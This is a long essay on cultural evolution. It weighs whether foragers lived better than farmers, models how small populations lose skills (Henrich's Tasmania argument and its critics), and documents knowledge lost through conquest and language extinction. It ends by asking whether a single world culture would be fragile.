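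This distorts the comparison, but the direction is unclear. Foragers on a rich coast may have eaten better and worked less than the !Kung, which would strengthen the case that something good was lost. But they were probably less equal, and they had more worth fighting over. The problem mostly doesn't affect the evidence from skeletons, because it comes from the foragers whom farmers actually replaced. This is a reason to trust the findings on height more than those on working hours.

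### Chiefs and slaves among foragers

Singh and Glowacki use the same argument to challenge many scholars' assumption that everyone in the Late Pleistocene, from about 129,000 to 11,500 years ago, lived in small, mobile and roughly equal bands. They list 34 regions where foragers settled for at least part of the year, often in large groups with marked inequality. Some settled foragers kept slaves. The Calusa of Florida lived mainly on fish and other wild food, but when the Spanish arrived in the sixteenth century, a hereditary ruler governed 50 to 60 Calusa villages, collected tribute, and supported full-time priests and soldiers.

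Settled, unequal forager societies tend to appear where food is plentiful, reliable and concentrated in one place. People there have little reason to move, and a family that controls the best fishing spot can make others work for access to it. Singh and Glowacki map 27 African sites, dating from about 130,000 to 40,000 years ago, where foragers exploited rich coasts or rivers, and infer that some Pleistocene societies were also settled and unequal. Even if such societies were rare, they could have included a large share of all people. If one of 500 equal patches of land held people as densely as the most crowded foragers of New Guinea, and the other 499 held them as thinly as the !Kung, about a quarter of everyone would live in the crowded one.

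This infers politics from food, and there is little direct evidence. Most signs of inequality come from Europe and the Mediterranean in the last 35,000 years, and archaeologists dispute them. At Sungir in Russia, mourners buried people about 34,000 years ago with thousands of ivory beads that must have taken thousands of hours to carve. The lack of older evidence is not conclusive, because the sea has risen about 120 metres since the coldest part of the last ice age, covering the coasts where large settlements were most likely. *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality* (2023) stays closer to the older view that lasting inequality was rare until about 11,000 years ago, but allows that inequality may have come and gone before then.

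The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow popularized the argument in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They describe the world before farming as "a carnival parade of political forms". The Cheyenne of the Great Plains lived for most of the year in small bands without chiefs, but for the autumn bison hunt they appointed leaders and a police force that could whip or kill people. Graeber and Wengrow conclude that people have always been able to create and abolish their institutions, and that neither farming nor cities forced them to accept rulers. They think people eventually lost the freedoms to move away, to disobey, and to change how they lived together.

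Morris, reviewing Graeber and Wengrow's book, thinks most of its facts are sound but its reasoning is flawed. Some theorists of social evolution had already explained cases like the Cheyenne by noting that people accept a boss while a big hunt needs one and scatter when the food runs out. Early cities without obvious rulers existed, but they were a small minority. He also complains that Graeber and Wengrow never say how many exceptions it would take to refute the theory they attack, and that a book about inequality contains almost no measurements of it. Stibbard-Hawkes, quoted in PsyPost's *Self interest not spontaneous generosity drives equality among Hadza hunter gatherers*, thinks Graeber and Wengrow's dislike of the noble savage idea leads them to dismiss societies that really are fairly equal.

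Their book still weakens the simple story of a fall from equality, because the societies that lost out included both egalitarian and slave-owning ones. The evidence supports narrower claims. Many foragers were taller than the farmers who followed them, and mobile foragers probably worked less and had no rulers. Foragers' children died about as often as farmers' children, and it is uncertain whether foragers were safer from violence. Whether they lived better overall depends on how much one values a few centimetres of height, ten fewer hours of work a week and the freedom to ignore a chief.

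People who had lived in two societies could in principle judge that. Graeber and Wengrow claim that colonists' children whom Native Americans captured and adopted almost always chose to stay. Most of these Native American peoples farmed as well as hunted, so the claim, even if true, would be weak evidence about life before farming. The historian Daniel Immerwahr checked the dissertation they cite and found that it does not support the claim. Its author concluded that, whatever their background, captives taken young usually came to prefer their captors' way of life and older ones usually did not.

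## Knowledge lost through farming, conquest and globalisation

When one people replaces another, the losers' skills usually disappear along with whatever made them lose. A society may lose because it has too few people, no horses or no resistance to smallpox, none of which means its knowledge of plants or weather was poor. People keep that kind of knowledge in their memories and habits, so it is lost when they die or when their children learn from somebody else.

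Suppose the villages of Overton and Netherby each have their own way of doing a hundred everyday jobs, from setting bones to storing seed, and Overton's way is better for sixty of them. If Overton's settlers replace Netherby's people, they will do sixty jobs better than the people they replaced and forty worse. If the two villages traded and talked instead, both could end up with the better method for all hundred. Real skills are harder to separate than this, and villagers do not always recognise the better method. Still, a culture that is better at most things can destroy many methods worth copying when it replaces another.

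### Manioc and the reasons behind a recipe

Some knowledge is hard to rescue because the people who use it may not be able to explain it. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon live largely on bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. Women scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp to separate the starch and fibre from the juice, boil the juice, and leave the solids to stand for two days before baking them. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich argues that boiling alone prevents immediate illness but can leave enough cyanide to damage the thyroid and nerves over several years. The later steps take hours and seem to do nothing, so a family is safer if the cook follows the recipe without asking what each step is for.

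Portuguese traders took manioc from Brazil to Africa from the sixteenth century, but they did not bring the Amazonian people who knew how to prepare it. African farmers have since developed good ways to prepare it, but in poor or war-torn districts some people still get konzo, a paralysis of the legs that follows weeks of eating badly prepared roots.

Critics reply that careful observation is enough to explain the recipe. A large dose of cyanide causes dizziness and vomiting within about four to six hours, as it did in an outbreak in Uganda in 2017, so people would soon have learned that bitter roots were dangerous. They could then have tried different treatments. Soaking the roots for four hours does nothing, but soaking them for a day can halve the cyanide, and soaking them for several days can reduce it more than sixfold. Amazonian farmers also chose to keep growing bitter varieties, which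 insects, animals and thieves leave alone. They could hardly have done that for thousands of years without knowing which roots were poisonous.

This probably explains most of the recipe, but it is a weaker explanation for steps that protect only against slow poisoning, because a cook who sees nobody fall ill that evening has no reason to do more. For the question of loss, it doesn't matter much who is right. If generations of cooks worked out the method by trial and error, newcomers would need a long time to repeat the work. If nobody knows why a step matters, the people who use it have no good answer to an official or missionary who calls it a waste of time.

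### How a small population can lose a skill

Knowledge may also fade without conquest, if too few people are left to learn from. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models this process to explain the loss of toolmaking knowledge in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia some 40,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago.

In the model, each learner copies the most skilled person of the previous generation. Take basket-making. Most copies are worse than the master's work, and α measures the usual shortfall. Copies also differ from one another, and β measures how much, so a few lucky or inventive learners end up better than the master. Henrich assumes that skills in the population and errors in copying both follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high values. On that curve, the best of *N*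 people is ahead of the average by about β ln *N*. The average copying error is −α + βε, where ε is a mathematical constant of about 0.577. The next generation's average is the master's skill plus the average error, so average skill changes by

Δ*z* = β ln *N* − α + βε = −α + β(ε + ln *N*).

A larger group has a better master to copy, which can make up for the losses in copying. Skill holds steady when Δ*z* is zero, and that happens when the number of learners is

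*N*\* = e^(α/β − ε).

A skill decays if it has fewer than *N*\* learners. The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to pass on. If the ratio is 7, *N*\* is e^6.423, or about 616 learners.

| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

In Henrich's model, each extra point of difficulty requires 2.7 times as many learners. He started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived. He left out children, divided the adults by sex because men and women did different work, and removed the oldest fifth, which left about 800 learners for each skill. That many learners can sustain any skill with a difficulty up to about 7.3. If the Tasmanians had earlier belonged to a network of 4,000 learners that included the mainland, their limit would have been 8.9. A skill of difficulty 8 would then have improved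 before the seas rose and decayed afterwards, while easier skills would have kept improving, but more slowly. A gifted person might occasionally reinvent the lost skill, but it would decay again as others copied it.

Children in small societies often learn from their parents rather than from the best expert. Henrich allowed for this by assuming that people copy the expert only a share *p* of the time. This multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation by *p*, which slows the change but does not move the threshold.

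### The dispute over Tasmania

Early observers recorded only about 24 kinds of tool in Tasmania. Mainland Aboriginal people had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes. At Rocky Cape in the north-west, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared from the island's sites by about 3,800 years ago, and Tasmanians later refused the fish that Europeans offered them. Meanwhile, their stone tools became smaller and finer, as the model predicts for an easier skill.

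Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up these things because they no longer needed them, for instance because seals were better food than fish. In reply, Henrich points to the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who lived on seals, birds and shellfish in a similar or harsher climate. They still fished with lines, nets and barbed spears, wore sewn skins, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. Unlike the Tasmanians, they had contact with larger peoples to the north.

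Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, disputed both the evidence and the model. They argue that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Long after they stopped using bone points, Tasmanians were still producing woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder to make. Many of the other missing tools may never have reached the island. Henrich acknowledged a suggestion that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, but said his argument did not depend on fishing.

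They object to the model's account of how people learn. Population size has no effect if everybody copies a parent of the same sex, or if everybody copies the majority. Learners can also make up for a poor teacher by practising longer. People whose nets catch 90 fish a day instead of 100 may accept the smaller catch, or trade more, instead of switching to a simpler method. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, had already shown that the effect of population becomes much weaker under a different definition of complexity.

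Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the assumption of pure parental copying is a special case. Putting *p* = 0 into the 2004 equation gives no change, and any larger value of *p* restores the threshold. They cited evidence that people in small societies usually learn from their parents first and then from somebody better, particularly when skill varies a lot. The Aka of central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters. They said little about Tasmania, leaving that evidence for a separate paper, and added that the theory does not depend on this one case.

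Comparisons between living or recent peoples do not settle the matter. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against some other cause, such as the risk of going hungry. Only two supported an effect of population, and both concerned peoples who grew food. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, likewise found that the larger groups in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups had richer and more complex toolkits. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that risk predicts foragers' toolkits better than population size does. Henrich and colleagues object that these studies count the people in each group, whereas the model concerns everyone who shares information, which can include many neighbouring groups. The objection is fair, but it means that most of the negative results could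 never have counted against the theory.

Experiments have also produced conflicting results. Maxime Derex and colleagues found in 2013 that larger groups of players were better at preserving the design of a complicated fishing net in a computer game. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four earlier participants. The planes improved from one generation to the next only when people saw those of a single participant, possibly because more examples overloaded their memory.

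The model shows that isolation could make a people lose its most difficult skills. It is much less certain that this happened in Tasmania, where the only undisputed loss was a simple tool. There are other possible cases in the Pacific. The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported in 1912 that people on the small Torres Islands, north of Vanuatu's main islands, had only flimsy bamboo rafts, although their ancestors must have arrived in seagoing canoes and there was no shortage of timber.

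### Farmers who stopped fishing

Farming displaced skills partly because farmers replaced the foragers who had them. Foragers on the coasts of Britain ate a great deal of seafood, which leaves a different mix of carbon isotopes in human bone from food grown on land. From these isotopes, Michael Richards and colleagues concluded in 2003 that people in Britain, even near the shore, almost stopped eating seafood when farming arrived around 4000 BC. Lucy Cramp and colleagues later found plenty of milk fat in early farmers' cooking pots but hardly any fat from fish. Some fishing probably continued, because seafood can make up as much as about a fifth of a diet without showing up in the bone evidence. But sea fish became a common food in England only around AD 1000.

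The immigrants who brought farming to Britain had not learned from local foragers where and when to fish, and they left few foragers alive who could teach them. Cattle and grain fed far more people than fishing had, so the farmers may not have missed this knowledge in ordinary years, but it would have been most useful when the harvest failed.

Farming also narrowed what people knew about plants. At Abu Hureyra in Syria, Gordon Hillman identified more than 150 kinds of wild plant among the remains of the foragers' food. Rice, wheat and maize now supply over half of the calories people get from plants. Early farmers kept gathering wild foods for a long time, so most of this knowledge probably faded slowly, as each generation relied more on its crops.

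### Epidemics and burned books

Colonisation often destroyed knowledge much faster. An epidemic can kill a healer or a boat-builder before they have trained a successor. In Henrich's model, a people that loses nine in ten of its learners can no longer maintain its hardest skills. If 616 learners could just preserve a skill, 62 would soon lose it. Tasmania is again an example, this time with a much better documented cause. The British settled there in 1803, and within about thirty years violence and disease had reduced the Aboriginal population to a few hundred. The last fluent speaker of a Tasmanian language died in 1905.

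Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte (2026), in *The forest of knowledge under global change*, say that disease, slavery and violence wiped out hundreds of Amazonian cultures after Europeans arrived. The paper's sources describe the plant use of 243 cultures, of which 48 no longer exist. Nobody had studied any of the cultures with extinct languages in depth, so the knowledge lost with them cannot be measured.

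Colonisers also suppressed knowledge deliberately. In 1562 the friar Diego de Landa burned Maya books at Maní in Yucatán because he thought they contained only superstition. Four Maya books from before the conquest survive, and they are mostly about astronomy and ritual. Eventually nobody could read the script, until scholars deciphered it in the twentieth century using stone inscriptions and Landa's own notes on its signs. The inscriptions are mainly about kings and wars, so they cannot replace whatever the burned books contained.

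### When children learn another language

In the modern world, a people can lose much of its knowledge without losing its members. Parents move to a town, or a school teaches in the national language, and the children grow up with different words and different things to talk about. Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) looked for the conditions in which this happens in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, comparing 6,511 spoken languages on 51 measures covering population, law, education policy, wealth and environment.

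Bromham and colleagues found that contact with other languages did not by itself put a language at risk, which suggests that people can live among speakers of other languages for a long time and keep their own. Languages were at greater risk where road networks were dense and where people had more years of schooling. Places with more schooling also have more wage work, towns and television, and the comparison can't fully separate their effects from those of schooling. Bromham and colleagues estimate that, without new efforts to prevent it, the rate of loss could triple within 40 years and more than 1,500 languages could disappear by 2100. That is about a fifth of the world's 7,000 languages, about half of which are already endangered, according to the Australian National University's *1,500 endangered languages at high risk*. At a rate of one language a month, only about 950 would disappear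 by 2100, so the larger figure depends on losses speeding up.

In 2021, Cámara-Leret and Bascompte studied how much medicinal knowledge depends on particular languages. According to the University of Zurich's *Language Extinction Triggers Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge*, they covered 3,597 medicinal plants with 12,495 uses among speakers of 236 indigenous languages in North America, north-west Amazonia and New Guinea. More than three quarters of the uses were known to speakers of only one language. Threatened languages accounted for over 86 per cent of this unique knowledge in North America and Amazonia, and 31 per cent in New Guinea. Fewer than 5 per cent of the plants were threatened, so the knowledge was much more likely to disappear than the plants.

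The 2026 study extended this to the whole Amazon basin and to food, building materials and other uses, drawing on 700 publications from 1504 to 2023. It found 5,796 native plants with at least one known use, and 74 per cent of the recorded uses were each reported from only one culture. If all the threatened languages disappeared along with their speakers' knowledge, the total would shrink by 26 per cent. Counting every report from an unnamed language as threatened raises the loss to 61 per cent.

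These studies probably exaggerate how much knowledge is unique to one people. Researchers have published nothing on the plant knowledge of half the Amazon's indigenous groups, and five groups account for 47 per cent of the reports. If ethnographers had written down a random 30 per cent of what each people knew, a remedy known to exactly two peoples would have a 42 per cent chance of being recorded for only one of them and a 9 per cent chance of being recorded for both. More than four fifths of the recorded remedies of that kind would look unique. The 2026 study also counts different parts of a plant as separate uses, which makes exact matches between peoples rarer.

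Knowledge can survive the loss of a language, and Cámara-Leret and colleagues call their assumption that it does not a worst case. In Papua New Guinea, language and knowledge are declining together. *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* reports that 58 per cent of some 6,000 secondary-school students were fluent in an indigenous language, against 91 per cent of their parents, and that the more fluent students knew more about local birds and plants. Yet in southern Ecuador, healers share remedies for a large number of illnesses, and the plants have almost entirely Spanish names (*Traditional medicinal plant use in Loja province*). Knowledge can pass into a new language when people keep gathering and using the plants, but many of the Papua New Guinean students had left the places where they would have done so.

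### Was the lost knowledge worth keeping?

One objection is that most of this knowledge was obsolete. Few people with a steel axe want to grind a stone one, and antibiotics treat pneumonia better than any herb. In South Waziristan, Pakistan, many people told researchers that they no longer prepare herbal medicines because they can go to a clinic or a pharmacy, according to *Keeping their own and integrating the other*. When people who have tried both methods drop the older one, that is good evidence that the new one suits them better. But war had driven many South Waziristan families into cities, so not everyone who stopped using herbs had freely compared the two.

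Another way to tell is to test the old methods against the new. In the late 1960s China's government asked scientists to find a new malaria drug because the parasite had become resistant to existing ones. The chemist Tu Youyou and her team collected about 2,000 traditional recipes and tested some 380 extracts from around 200 herbs. Nearly all were useless or weak. Sweet wormwood also gave poor results until Tu read a fourth-century recipe that soaked the herb in cold water instead of boiling it, and realised that heat might be destroying the active substance. The resulting drug, artemisinin, is the basis of standard malaria treatment and has saved millions of lives.

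This supports the reply for most old remedies but not for the stock as a whole, since one success in hundreds of trials was worth more than all the other trials cost. It also shows that how a plant is prepared can matter as much as which plant is used. Researchers can test only the knowledge that somebody has passed on or written down, so it is hard to say how much the world has already lost.

Agreement between unrelated peoples is an easier clue to get about which remedies work. Haris Saslis-Lagoudakis and colleagues found in 2012 that people in Nepal, New Zealand and southern Africa had independently chosen medicines from many of the same plant families and genera, and that these groups contained more sources of modern drugs than others did. This suggests that a remedy known to only one small people is less likely to work than one that several peoples found separately. Uses known in only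 one language are the easiest to lose and, on average, perhaps the least valuable.

Knowledge can also work well but not be worth the labour of using it. Around Lake Titicaca, farmers once grew potatoes on raised beds separated by water channels, which protected the plants from frost, but they abandoned most of the beds centuries ago. In the 1980s the archaeologist Clark Erickson and local villagers rebuilt some and harvested far more potatoes per hectare than their neighbours did on ordinary fields. But the beds took a great deal of labour, and most villagers had other uses for their time and gave them up again when development agencies stopped paying for the work.

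### Skills that people recovered

Australia has had more success with cultural burning, the Aboriginal practice of lighting small, controlled fires to manage land. Colonists stopped it in most places. Cosmos' *Fire data shifts human arrival in Tasmania back 2,000 years* describes ancient burning as adapted to each kind of vegetation, and says Aboriginal people have recently brought the practice back in large parts of the country. In western Arnhem Land, where elders still remembered how to do it, rangers began a large programme in 2006. They burn patches early in the dry season so that the fierce late fires have less fuel. In the first seven years, greenhouse gas emissions from fires there fell by more than a third compared with the previous decade.

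Written records can help preserve knowledge, but they seldom contain everything a learner needs. Researchers working with Cashinahua herbalists in the Peruvian Amazon recorded 467 medicinal plants, 79 of which had no medicinal use reported in the scientific literature. In 2018 they gave the herbalists printed transcripts in their own language, according to the *Ethnobotanical inventory of medicinal plants used by Cashinahua (Huni Kuin) herbalists*. A young Cashinahua can learn from the transcripts which leaf to pick, but would still need a teacher to learn how to recognise the illness.

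Hawaiians found such a teacher abroad. Their ancestors had navigated to the islands by the stars, the swells and the flight of birds, but by the twentieth century nobody in Hawaii could navigate long distances this way. In 1976 Mau Piailug, from the Micronesian island of Satawal, guided the double canoe Hōkūleʻa some 4,000 kilometres from Hawaii to Tahiti without instruments. The Hawaiian Nainoa Thompson later studied with him and navigated the same voyage in 1980. Satawal had about 500 people, far fewer than Henrich's model would require for such a difficult skill, although its sailors visited other islands where people also navigated. Piailug agreed to teach outsiders partly because few young people at home still wanted to learn.

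## Whether a single world culture would be fragile

The Hawaiians could relearn navigation because sailors on Satawal still practised it. If every island had given it up, nobody could have taught them. The argument that a single world culture would be fragile applies the same reasoning to whole ways of life. If most people shared the same deep culture and it contained a serious mistake, nearly everybody would make that mistake. No other society would be doing better, so there would be no example to copy and no rival to take over.

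Hanson thinks people inside a culture often can't correct such a mistake. In *To Innovate, Unify or Fragment?* he compares cultures to peacocks. Peahens prefer males with grand tails, so a hen that chose a plain mate would have plain sons, whom other hens would reject. The species therefore keeps its burdensome tails, and only a species without them can do better. Hanson believes cultures often fall into similar traps and that competition between them has rescued humanity so far. He cites the repeated fall of fairly isolated empires, but this is weak evidence because states in Bennett's model collapse without any decay in their customs.

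### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose each culture has a 20 per cent chance of ruining itself in a century. If cultures fail independently, the chance that two both fail is 0.2², or 4 per cent, and for *n* cultures it is 0.2ⁿ. But some causes of failure may strike everyone. Let *s* be the chance of a shared cause that ruins all cultures at once, and *q* the chance that a culture otherwise ruins itself for reasons of its own. The chance that all of them fail is

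*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*ⁿ.

The table keeps each culture's total risk at 20 per cent and changes only how much of it is shared.

| Number of cultures | No shared cause | 1% chance of a shared cause | 5% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.6% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

The first few independent cultures provide most of the protection. Once there are five, adding more hardly helps if there is any shared cause of failure, because the total risk can't fall below *s*. Variety doesn't make failures rarer, but it means other cultures remain when one fails. With ten independent cultures, two fail in an average century, and the chance that at least one does is 89 per cent.

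Hanson has remarked that it matters little whether the world now has one deep culture or ten. If each culture had a 20 per cent risk of failing, the number would matter a great deal, provided the ten were independent. Hanson is closer to being right if failure is very likely, for example if each culture has only a one in twenty chance of suiting new conditions.

Surviving cultures also have to be able to help the others. In *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues (2023) simulated groups that invent tools, lose them and occasionally exchange migrants. When one group loses a tool, a visitor from another can bring it back, which they call "cultural rescue". With their figures, a single group of 400 people has a one in 4,000 chance of losing a given tool in each time step, while two groups of 200 have a one in four million chance of both losing it in the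 same step.

Dividing the population brings that advantage only if people in the same group tend to forget together rather than independently. Ben-Oren and colleagues add that groups in close contact probably live in similar conditions, so a tool may become useless to all of them at once, which would be a shared cause in the table.

### Maize, species and firms

By 1970 about 85 per cent of the maize in the United States carried one inherited trait, called Texas cytoplasm. It made the male flowers sterile, which saved seed companies the work of removing them by hand. It also made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. The disease spread from the Gulf coast to the Midwest in a single summer. The average yield fell 16 per cent, from 85.9 bushels an acre in 1969 to 72.4 in 1970, and some southern farmers lost at least half their crop. Scientists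 in the Philippines had reported in 1961 that maize with this trait was unusually prone to the disease, but American breeders attributed this to local conditions.

The yield recovered to 88.1 bushels in 1971, partly because the weather was less favourable to the fungus and partly because seed companies still had lines without the trait and went back to removing the flowers by hand. This supports the claim that uniformity is dangerous and that variety kept in reserve is useful. But plant scientists found the cause and breeders changed the seed, so recovery did not depend on some farmers driving out others. The analogy is also imperfect, because a fungus evolves to attack whichever host is most common. Falling birth rates and bad schooling don't spread that way, although frauds and rumours may travel further where people think alike.

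As evidence from nature, Hanson says that more biological innovation has occurred on land than at sea, and more near coasts and rivers than far from them. On Overcoming Bias he has also argued that more of today's species descend from fragmented habitats such as rivers, coral reefs and rainforests. He names no studies in either post, but biologists have found a similar pattern. About half of all fish species live in fresh water, which makes up a tiny fraction of the water on Earth. Wolfgang Kiessling and colleagues reported in 2010 that reefs produced new groups of marine animals faster than other sea floors, and that many of these groups later spread elsewhere.

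But new species are not necessarily improvements. When a ridge divides a river, the fish on each side may become separate species while still living as their ancestors did. One of Hanson's readers objected that counts of species are hard to interpret, since there are an astounding number of beetle species and only three of elephant. The same reader cited the rule that the number of species on an island grows roughly as its area to the power of 0.29. By that rule, if an island were divided into ten equal parts, each part would hold about half as many species as the whole did. Together they could hold up to five times as many, if no two parts shared a species. But the rule predicts only the number of species, not which of them will prosper.

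Darwin's view on that question differed from Hanson's. In *On the Origin of Species* he argued that isolation helps to form new species, but that a large area matters more for producing species that last and spread. Species from small, isolated places tend to lose when they meet species from larger areas. For example, a snake that arrived on Guam around the time of the Second World War wiped out most of the native forest birds. Darwin thought the best conditions were those of a large continent that sank enough to become islands and later rose to form a continent again, because species would form separately and then compete.

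The evidence from industry is mixed too. Hanson argues that industries with many small firms innovate more, but in *To Innovate, Unify or Fragment?* he also writes that larger cities, firms and economies innovate more per head, other things being equal. The economists Zoltan Acs and David Audretsch found both effects in American data in 1988. Industries dominated by a few firms produced fewer innovations, but industries made up mostly of large firms produced more. In 2005 Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that British firms patented most when competition was moderate. Where competition was fiercest, a firm could expect rivals to take most of the profit from a new product. Later work on American firms did not find the same pattern. The comparison with cultures is also limited, because a firm can sell a better engine but nobody earns much by inventing a better rule about inheritance.

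### Groups that meet only occasionally

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested whether partly separate groups invent more. They put 144 students into groups of six and gave each student 72 turns to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. Each remedy combined three ingredients, and the six starting ingredients allowed 56 combinations. Two of these combinations produced new ingredients, each of which opened its own path of further improvements. After three steps along either path, a student could go further only by combining the latest ingredients from both.

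In half of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after every turn. Each of the other groups was split into three pairs. Each pair worked alone for 36 turns, and then single players began making short visits to other pairs.

The fully connected groups did better at first but usually stopped improving after about 35 turns. Six of these twelve groups reached the end of one path and four reached the end of the other, but none reached both. Of the twelve partly connected groups, seven reached both, and all seven then combined them. Players copied a useful new ingredient within two turns in almost 70 per cent of cases. Once a whole connected group was on one path, the first steps along the other produced worse remedies than its members already had, so no one took them.

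The game was built so that progress required combining two lines of invention, and it was easy to learn from others. In an earlier experiment, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had players search a map for the most valuable spot. Players could reach any spot in one move, and the better-connected groups did better. Separation also doesn't guarantee variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs happened to take the same path.

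Evidence from the Pacific seems to count against the idea that a single world culture would be fragile. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing equipment of ten island peoples at the time of early European contact. Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and the tools had more parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef had one part, while a crab trap with a baited lever had 16. Contact between islands also seemed to help. Yap, in frequent contact with other islands, had 43 kinds of tools for about 4,800 people, while the more isolated Manus had 28 for 13,000.

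Of the five peoples with the most contact, four had more kinds of tool than expected for their population, and four of the five more isolated peoples had fewer. That is suggestive, but a split at least that lopsided in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in ten. The link between population and the number of kinds of tool also doesn't seem to hold among foragers. Collard and colleagues suggest that population might matter only above about 12,000 people, roughly the size of the largest forager group they had studied.

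More contact can help isolated islanders because it keeps difficult skills from disappearing, but it can hold back a closely connected group because it draws people towards the same solutions. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) includes both effects in a simulation of 600 people. The simulated people learn from others in their own group, sometimes make mistakes and occasionally visit another group. The simulation also sets how many different items a person must already know before inventing a more complex one.

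A single group of 600 did best when variety didn't matter for invention, five groups of 120 did best when it mattered a little, and ten groups of 60 did best when it mattered a lot. Sixty groups of ten never did best, because such small groups kept losing their hardest skills. More frequent visits reduced the benefit of being divided, because the groups grew alike before they had developed anything different to share. A Pacific island with a few thousand people probably had too little contact, while the students who saw everything had too much.

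With more than eight billion people and plentiful written records, the world today is less likely to lose a skill than to become too uniform. But people can try different approaches without living apart. Derex and colleagues point out that physicists and biologists learn different things although they can read each other's work, and that research on atomic nuclei led to medical scanners. Specialists supply this variety in technology, but almost nobody specializes in trying out new norms, such as a different system of marriage. The argument for keeping cultures only partly connected is therefore stronger for norms than for technology, although the experiments tested only technical problems.

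Variety also has costs. *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues) argues that people who differ have more ideas to combine but find it harder to understand one another and work together.

### Whether the world already has one culture

Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested whether national values have become more alike. They used answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part in the World Values Survey at least twice between 1981 and 2022. They measured the spread of the countries' average answers to each of 40 questions, and it grew for 27 of them. It rose by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 per cent for whether children should learn obedience. In Australia the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while in Pakistan it rose from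 32 to 49 per cent.

Neighbouring countries became more alike over the same period, so the world seems to be sorting into regions. Most of the divergence came from rich Western countries moving towards personal freedom while others moved less or stayed where they were. The others may be on a different path, or only behind on the same one. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between about 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both places moved in the same direction, but the gap between them grew by half. Pakistan's change on obedience is better evidence of a separate path. The divergence has also slowed. Among the 33 countries surveyed in all three decades from the 1990s to the 2010s, values moved apart between the first two decades but not reliably after that.

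Hanson calls the result "mildly good news" in *World Value Drift*. He thinks the world's elites are probably much closer to the Western trend than their compatriots are, and that other people tend to follow elites eventually. He gives no figures, and a survey of whole populations can't settle the question. But Jackson and Medvedev cite an analysis that supports him, which found that more educated people around the world are culturally closer to Americans.

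Institutions and family size have converged more than attitudes. In the early 1990s the sociologist John Meyer and his colleagues found that primary schools in rich and poor countries taught much the same subjects and gave them similar shares of the week. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, although many governments ignore parts of it. Women worldwide had about five children each in the 1960s and now have a little over two. In Iran the number fell from more than six to about two within a generation, under a government that rejects much of Western family law. However, women in Chad and Somalia still have about six children, and nearly forty countries allow same-sex marriage while more than sixty punish homosexual acts.

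Fragility depends on how far countries would fail together. Iran and Sweden disagree about divorce, religion and the place of women, yet both have too few births to replace their populations. Perhaps they share a deeper culture that surveys miss, as Hanson suspects. But if modern life makes children costly everywhere, as Fernández-Villaverde argues, low fertility has a shared cause, and adding ordinary national cultures would not protect against it. Only groups that keep modern life at a distance, such as the Amish, would escape it.

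The Amish also show that the world is not a complete monoculture. Even Hanson expects groups like them to eventually replace the dominant culture, which could not happen in a true monoculture because it would have no rivals.

### Correcting a mistake that everybody makes

Some of Hanson's readers doubt that a dominant culture would drift into disaster. One compared such a culture to the QWERTY keyboard, which became standard in the nineteenth century and is now very hard to change. Economists have long cited QWERTY as an inferior standard that survived through habit, but Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found in 1990 that the evidence for a better layout was poor. The reader argued that a standard that has beaten its competitors is often good enough to last, and that something new can still replace it, as speech or direct links to the brain might one day replace keyboards.

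That reply works only if something new can develop somewhere. Europeans used Roman numerals for more than a thousand years before a better system arrived from India by way of the Arab world. If all the world's traders had used Roman numerals, one of their own societies would have had to invent the better system. Cultures do sometimes change from within. Almost every state in history had allowed slavery, and campaigners in the countries that profited from it ended it by law, mostly within about a century. Abolition made the world morally better, whether or not it made any society more adaptive. Many of the earliest campaigners were Quakers, a small religious society whose members lived by stricter rules than their neighbours. A shared culture may therefore correct itself if it tolerates groups like that.

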